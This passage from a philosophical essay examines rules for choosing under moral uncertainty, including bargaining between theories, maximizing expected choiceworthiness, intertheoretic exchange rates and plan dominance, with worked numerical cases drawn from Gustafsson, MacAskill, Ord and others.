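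Gustafsson says it is hard to see how a conscientious person could do anything but go up in Case One, though he does not prove that she must. If she has only the two rankings and her credences to go on, and treats the theories alike in other respects, her alternatives are to follow the less credible theory, regard both options as permissible, or leave the choice to chance. Following a theory because it is less credible makes no sense, but the other two alternatives need closer examination.

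A rule that permits both options does not require anyone to go up at both choices, so it escapes the letter of the argument. It would have to be extremely permissive, however. Suppose the news raises the agent's credence in the theory it supports to 0.99, and going up gains 1 unit on that theory but loses 100 on the other. Conditional on either theory, going up at both choices changes her expectation by

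0.99·1 − 0.01·100 = −0.01.

A rule that uses only rankings and credences must give the same verdict here as in a case where the possible loss is tiny. To avoid requiring the worse plan here, it has to let her act on a theory with 1 per cent of her credence whenever two theories conflict over two options. That rule also lets her go up at both choices. She could add plan dominance as a requirement, but then whether she may go up at choice a would depend on what she would have done at choice b, which violates Decision-Tree Separability.

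Choosing at random does not help either. If ε is 0.1 and she goes up with probability q at each choice in Case Two, her expected value on either theory is 4 − 0.6q, which is below 4 unless q is zero.

### Bargaining between theories

Lotteries like this one appear in accounts that treat moral uncertainty as a negotiation between theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a solution from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let d1 and d2 be the values on T1 and T2 of the disagreement point, the outcome that stands in for a failure to agree. The agent chooses the option or lottery x that maximizes

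(V1(x) − d1)^p1 · (V2(x) − d2)^p2,

where p1 and p2 are her credences. She needs no exchange rate, because multiplying all of T2's values by ten multiplies every product by the same factor.

The result depends on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if the point's value on each theory equals that of the theory's worst option, the solution for two opposed options is a lottery whose probabilities match the agent's credences. With ε at 0.1, she then goes up with probability 0.6 at each choice in Case Two. This is worth 3.64 on either theory, less than the 4 she would get by going down at both choices.

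One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own examples shows the same failure without any learning. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk, while the common-sense theory slightly favours giving to the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If she treats the decisions separately, she flips a coin for each, which is worth 0 on both theories, given the numbers in the example. If she treats them as one choice among four combinations, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both.

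Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how one divides up decisions the problem of small worlds. It was one reason they tentatively preferred maximizing expected choiceworthiness in 2019. But in the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they call bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule settles Jenny's case, because it counts plans as options and she can decide on all four combinations now. An agent at a in Case Two, however, can no longer decide anything about b.

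Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another disagreement point, doing nothing, which gives a better result. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 on both theories. Each theory then has a third value, and so a second difference to compare with the first. With ε at 0.1, the solution is to go down at a, at b and in Case One. So a rule can depart from the more credible theory in Case One without comparing value across theories, which Gustafsson found hard to imagine.

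But the escape depends on the numbers. If going up is worth 8 instead of 5 on the theory that the paper supports, the solution at each choice is to go up with probability 0.4. That plan is worth 4.48 on either theory, but always going up is worth 5.2, so the rule violates plan dominance by being too cautious. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt themselves note that maximizing the product amounts to risk aversion under moral uncertainty.

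Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops an account modelled on markets. As in Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule, the theories have representatives who make deals, and a lottery decides between them when the options can't be divided. Each representative is certain that her theory is true and owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Her contracts can cover later choices.

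Unlike Gustafsson, Lloyd considers what happens to these contracts when the agent learns something. In one of his cases, she has equal credence in two theories and a 20 per cent chance of receiving 100 further units of a resource. Much more is at stake on the first theory if those units are used badly, so its representative gives up influence over an earlier choice in return for a promise that 75.21 of the units will go to a use it favours. If the units arrive, Lloyd holds that only 55.04 should go to that use, because the representatives would have agreed on that amount had they known the units were coming. He treats changes in moral credence the same way, so the agent should do what the representatives would have arranged if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

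This provision undoes the agreement that would help in Case Two. Before the paper arrives, both representatives would agree to go down at both choices, since each expects 4 with the agreement and 3.64 without it. But once the paper supports T1, the agent has to ask what they would have agreed on if she had always known this. She could not then have faced choice b, so T1's representative would have had nothing to gain by promising to go down at a. The agreement therefore lapses, and the agent goes up with probability 0.6. The same happens at b, so she ends up with the plan worth 3.64. She also ends up with that plan under the lottery version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule, unless she keeps the earlier agreement. Lloyd could keep the agreement in force, but he rejects that because it would leave the agent governed by her past credences, which is also Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice.

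## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness: consistent but arbitrary

Gustafsson points out that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is guaranteed to satisfy plan dominance as long as the agent uses the same exchange rates between theories throughout. This works because the rates can stay the same when she changes her mind about which theory is true, whereas an agreement between theories can lapse. But he objects that nothing seems to determine what the rates should be.

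### Why a fixed rate is enough

Gustafsson states this result without proving it, but the proof is short. Suppose the agent has credences p1, …, pn in theories T1, …, Tn, and positive rates r1, …, rn convert each theory's units into a common unit. Let Ej(A) be the expectation of plan A conditional on theory Tj. The plan's score at the start is

p1·r1·E1(A) + … + pn·rn·En(A).

If plan B has a higher expectation than plan A on every theory she has credence in, every term with positive credence is larger for B, so B scores higher. Plan dominance therefore never excludes the plan with the highest score.

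But she chooses one step at a time, after hearing some news N and updating her credences. Through theory Tj, an option x then adds pj·rj·P(N, given Tj)·Vj(x) to the starting score. Since pj·P(N, given Tj) equals P(N)·P(Tj, given N), x adds a total of

P(N)·[P(T1, given N)·r1·V1(x) + … + P(Tn, given N)·rn·Vn(x)].

The bracketed term is the expected choiceworthiness of x after the news. Her choice does not affect P(N), so the option that looks best after the news also adds the most to the starting score. If more choices follow, we can apply the same reasoning to each, working backwards from the last. She never has to consider options she can no longer reach, so she also satisfies Decision-Tree Separability.

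Gustafsson uses Case Three to check whether the rule satisfies plan dominance, assuming that the two theories' values are comparable. In Case Two, with ε at 0.1, the rule's prescriptions change with the exchange rate between the theories, given here in T1 units per T2 unit.

| Rate | At a | At b | Expectation on T1 | Expectation on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down | Down | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | Down | Up | 2.8 | 4.6 |
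| 1/10 | Up | Down | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 1/10 at a, 10 at b | Up | Up | 3.4 | 3.4 |

At a rate of 10, for example, going up at a is worth 0.6·5 + 0.4·10 = 7 and going down is worth 0.6·4 + 0.4·40 = 18.4. At b, going up is worth 0.4·1 + 0.6·50 = 30.4 and going down is worth 25.6. The resulting plan is poor according to T1, but no other plan is better on both theories. In general, she goes up at a only if the rate is below 1/2 and up at b only if it is above 2. No single rate meets both conditions, so she goes up at both choices only if she changes the rate between them.

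The proof also relies on the rule being a plain weighted average. MacAskill and Ord are open to replacing it with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility, if that is the right way to handle ordinary risk. That change would remove the guarantee. Suppose again that going up in Case Two is worth 8 instead of 5 on the theory the paper supports, that the rate is 1, and that a cautious agent treats a 0.6 chance of the better result as if it were 0.36. At each choice, going up is worth 1 + 0.36·7 = 3.52 to her, so she goes down and gets 4, even though going up at both choices has an expectation of 5.2 on either theory. Someone this cautious may also reject plan dominance, since the principle compares plain expectations.

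MacAskill and Ord defend the rule without mentioning plans. They argue that people use the same decision theory whether they are unsure about biology or the weather, so it would be arbitrary to switch to another one for morality. This holds even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to a dollar for a bet that returns ten dollars if the digit is a 7. This is a good reason to treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty when the values are comparable, and MacAskill and Ord restrict the rule to such cases, but it does not help us find the rate.

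### Looking for common ground

A natural way to find a rate is to look for something two theories agree on. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both proposed versions of this method. In Sepielli's version, if two theories agree on the ratio of the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C, the agent treats the difference between A and B as equally large on both theories.

Gustafsson and Torpman objected in 2014 that matching theories in pairs can lead to a contradiction. Let u1, u2 and u3 be the sizes of one unit on T1, T2 and T3. Suppose we get u1 = 2u2 from the options on which T1 and T2 agree, u2 = 2u3 from those on which T2 and T3 agree, and u3 = 2u1 from those on which T3 and T1 agree. Then u3 = 2u1 = 4u2 = 8u3, which is impossible.

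In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord derive a contradiction from only two theories. Annie and Betty are sixteen, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, saving the second woman adds as much value as saving the first. If prioritarian value is the square root of years lived, each rescue adds √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. But if the women are sixty-four, each rescue adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about seventeen utilitarian ones. Sepielli has since abandoned the proposal.

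Tarsney defends a more modest version, on which we can often make precise comparisons between theories that share enough principles. If two theories both value pleasure, an agent should assume that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on each, unless she believes something that explains a difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that she needs any such belief. That is a fair point about the sceptic, but many people do have such beliefs. Susan's doubt about chimpanzees, for example, gives her no reason to think that human welfare has changed in value.

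People also often make these comparisons when they talk about morality. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Laura used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong, and now she thinks it is outrageous. She seems to be comparing how wrong theft is on her old view with how wrong it is on her new one. A sceptic could say that theft has only moved down her ranking of acts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that rankings could not explain why it seems sensible to hedge against a serious wrong, but someone who still accepts the 2014 position need not share that intuition. The examples show that comparisons are easy when two views differ on one point, but they don't provide an exchange rate between utilitarianism and Kantianism.

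### Starting from overall judgements

In 2022 Gustafsson considered two newer proposals. Stefan Riedener based the first on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both rank risky prospects consistently, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Riedener replaces the individuals with moral theories and society's evaluation with the agent's overall moral evaluation. If her overall judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and never contradict a judgement shared by all her theories, they amount to a weighted sum of the theories' values. Dividing each theory's weight by her credence in it then gives the exchange rates.

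Gustafsson objects that many different sets of overall judgements satisfy these conditions. In Case One, with ε at 0.1, someone who judges that going up is better overall has a rate below 1/2, and someone who judges that going down is better has a rate above 1/2. Both can be consistent, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

*Moral Uncertainty* adds that the proposal gets the order of explanation wrong. Kate has 80 per cent credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she has a strong duty to give much of it to the very poor. It seems that she should give, but only because so much more is at stake if Singer is right. She cannot work out the stakes from a conclusion that already depends on them. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, in effect accepts the proposal's order. On his view, comparisons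 result from reasoning well about what to do under uncertainty and do not exist before that reasoning. This avoids the circle, but it yields a single rate only if the standards of good reasoning rule out every other rate, which consistency alone does not do.

Still, the theorem supports one of Gustafsson's conclusions. An agent whose overall judgements are consistent in this sense acts as if she had fixed rates, even if she has never thought about them, so she cannot avoid having rates by refusing to choose any.

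### A universal scale of moral value

The other proposal is that all moral theories measure value on the same scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it by analogy with mass. Some philosophers think facts about mass are only facts about how objects compare with one another. Others think each object has a definite mass of its own, so there could be a world just like this one except that everything is twice as massive. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take the second kind of view about moral value, on which each option has a definite amount of choiceworthiness and moral theories are rival hypotheses about how much.

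It follows that a theory can have amplified variants, which rank options and the differences between them as the original theory does, but make every difference larger by the same factor. Formally, T′ is an amplified variant of T if VT′(x) = k·VT(x) + c for every option x, where k and c are constants and k > 1.

*Moral Uncertainty* offers a case where there is a real difference between such theories. A woman gives the welfare of her friends and family, say, ten times the weight of strangers' welfare, and then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She may have decided that personal relationships add no value, so that her friends and family now matter only as much as strangers did. Or she may have decided that she stands in a valuable relationship to everyone, so that strangers now matter as much as her friends and family did. Both changes make her a utilitarian, but everything matters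 ten times as much after the second change as after the first. She might be disappointed by the first change and feel a new connection to strangers after the second.

Gustafsson grants the scale but argues that the arbitrariness moves to how an agent divides her credence among versions of a theory. Let Utilitarianism 2 be an amplified variant of Utilitarianism 1. The standard arguments for utilitarianism, including the one from Harsanyi's theorem, support both versions equally, so she has no grounds for dividing her credence between them in any particular way, yet her decisions depend on how she does it. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in utilitarianism, and Utilitarianism 2 is amplified tenfold. If all of that credence goes to Utilitarianism 1, utilitarian differences count in her calculation with a weight of 0.5. If it all goes to Utilitarianism 2, they count with a weight of 5. The total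 weight can even be infinite if she spreads her credence over infinitely many versions. This happens if half of it goes to the unamplified version, a quarter to one amplified twofold, an eighth to one amplified fourfold and so on, because each version then adds the same amount.

*Moral Uncertainty* had already offered an answer to this objection in 2020. People should divide their credence among amplified variants as they divide it among moral theories, by considering cases and arguments. If the woman became a utilitarian because utilitarianism is simpler, she should mostly believe the smaller version. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is that she is close to some people and not others, she should mostly believe the larger one. Neither reason supports a version in which strangers matter a million times more than she used to think.

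This is a better answer than Gustafsson allows when he says it is hard to see how any argument could favour one variant over another. Multiplying every theory's values by ten changes no decision, so an agent needs only the relative sizes of her theories' values, and her reasons for replacing one view with another can bear on those. But the woman's reasons connect utilitarianism to the partial view she used to hold, so someone who came to utilitarianism from a different view could reasonably arrive at different relative sizes. Theories as far apart as utilitarianism and Kantianism may have no such connection.

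### Ranges of rates

Even in favourable cases, intuition tends to give a range of rates. In a rough estimate for Singer's view, MacAskill and Ord put the cost of doing as much good as saving a poor child's life at about $3,400. On the common-sense view, letting a child drown to save that much money would be wrong, and they think it would still be wrong if paying gave the child only a one in ten chance of being saved. At one in a hundred, they are much less sure. So the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. Someone with at least 10 per cent credence in his view should give, and someone with less than 1 per cent may keep the money. Between those figures, the answer depends on where in the range the rate lies.

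Jennifer Rose Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, shows how to represent such ranges. Her "easy problem" is how to compare theories that each assign numerical values, which is the problem Gustafsson raises. She thinks it can probably be solved, though she admits that each existing solution faces significant objections. Her "hard problem" is what to do about theories that only rank options, though she doubts that many credible theories are like this. A theory that merely ranked giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, could not imply that the bombing was much worse than the smaller gift. Her solution is to represent a theory by a set of value functions when no single one is accurate, much as we give Chile's latitude as a range. The same method can represent two precise theories that are only roughly comparable.

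The agent then needs a rule for choosing with a set of functions. Carr discusses Isaac Levi's rule, which permits any option that is best according to at least one function in the set. In Case Two, with rates from 1/10 to 10, this permits going up at a, because of the low rates, and going up at b, because of the high ones. It therefore permits the plan that is worse on both theories. Carr notes that the rule can permit bad sequences of this kind and describes Brian Weatherson's repair, which requires a single function in the set to support every choice in the sequence. Extended to plans, this requirement rules out going up at both a and b. But whether the agent may go up at b then depends on what she would have done at a, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. Using a single rate avoids this problem, which is a reason to settle on one even if nothing favours it over nearby rates.

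Carr prefers an approach without theories. The agent divides her credence among hypotheses about particular acts, such as that an act is acceptable or that it is monstrous, and defines each hypothesis by its place relative to the others. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr's earlier paper on this approach, argues that comparisons between hypotheses need justification as much as comparisons between theories do. According to the reply, they are justified in one kind of case, when the agent is torn between her own moral intuitions and builds every hypothesis using the same unit of value. This would cover the woman who is unsure how much strangers matter, but not someone who is unsure whether to accept another philosopher's complete theory.

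In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) compares desires instead of moral values. The agent asks how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, weights the strength of each desire by her credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest total. All the numbers measure how strongly one person wants something, so they share a scale. Richard Bradley has objected that it makes no sense to compare desires across suppositions. But Makins notes that people seem to do this all the time, such as when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

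On this approach, the agent's own concerns set the exchange rate. If her desires are proportional to each theory's values, the proof about fixed rates still applies. But Makins does not require proportional desires, because he thinks it can be rational to weigh morality against self-interest. Suppose she wants outcomes worth 5, 4 and 1 with strengths 3, 1 and 0, whichever theory she imagines to be true. At each choice in Case Two, with ε at 0.1, going up is worth 0.6·3 = 1.8 to her and going down is worth 1, so she goes up both times and violates plan dominance. This need not worry Makins, who asks what is rational given a person's desires, but Gustafsson asks what a conscientious person would do, and such a person also wants to know how strongly she ought to care.

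### Arbitrariness or certainty

Gustafsson concludes that the rule "might still be our best approach to moral uncertainty", even if its recommendations are to some extent arbitrary, because an agent who uses arbitrary rates still satisfies plan dominance.

This is a reasonable ranking of the two faults. My Favourite Theory leads an agent to go up at both choices in Case Two, even though every theory she takes seriously counts against that plan. If she instead uses an arbitrary rate of 10, T1 counts against her plan but T2 supports it. Still, consistency is a weak constraint, because by making T2's units small enough, she could follow T1 in nearly every conflict, even after coming to think it almost certainly false. The rule gives sensible advice only if something rules out such rates, so it needs at least the rough comparisons that MacAskill and Ord make about Singer.

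She may also have no reason to keep an arbitrary rate. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because he sees no reason to defer to an earlier plan, and a rate picked earlier may seem no different. The best reply is that she may still accept the rate when she acts, as she might accept a view of how much honesty matters compared with kindness. She would then be applying her current standards rather than deferring to an earlier decision. But if she regards the rate as a mere convention, nothing in her present view stops her from picking a new one at b.

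Gustafsson ends by raising the possibility that rationality requires moral certainty. If it is irrational to have credence in more than one theory, a rational person needs no exchange rate, and My Favourite Theory and its rivals all prescribe the same acts for her. She would have to be certain of some theory, though not necessarily the true one. Gustafsson admits that this does not help someone who is uncertain, since it does not tell her which theory to believe. He leaves that question to moral philosophy.

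There are good reasons to doubt that rationality requires this. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, points out that many philosophers accept the opposite requirement, that a rational person gives some credence to everything except logical falsehoods. He is more persuaded by the ordinary facts that thoughtful people have disagreed about morality for centuries without converging, that societies have come to condemn practices such as slavery that they once accepted, and that people are overconfident in fields where psychologists can check their answers. When asked for ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the right figure, people miss far more than 10 per cent of the time.

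Certainty also creates a problem in Gustafsson's own cases. Updating on evidence by conditional probability can never lower a credence of 1. So an agent who is certain of T1 will stay certain of it even if she reads the new paper and finds a compelling argument for T2 in it. She avoids the bad plan in Case Two only because no argument can change her mind, but Gustafsson rejected resolute choice partly because a conscientious person does not ignore moral evidence.
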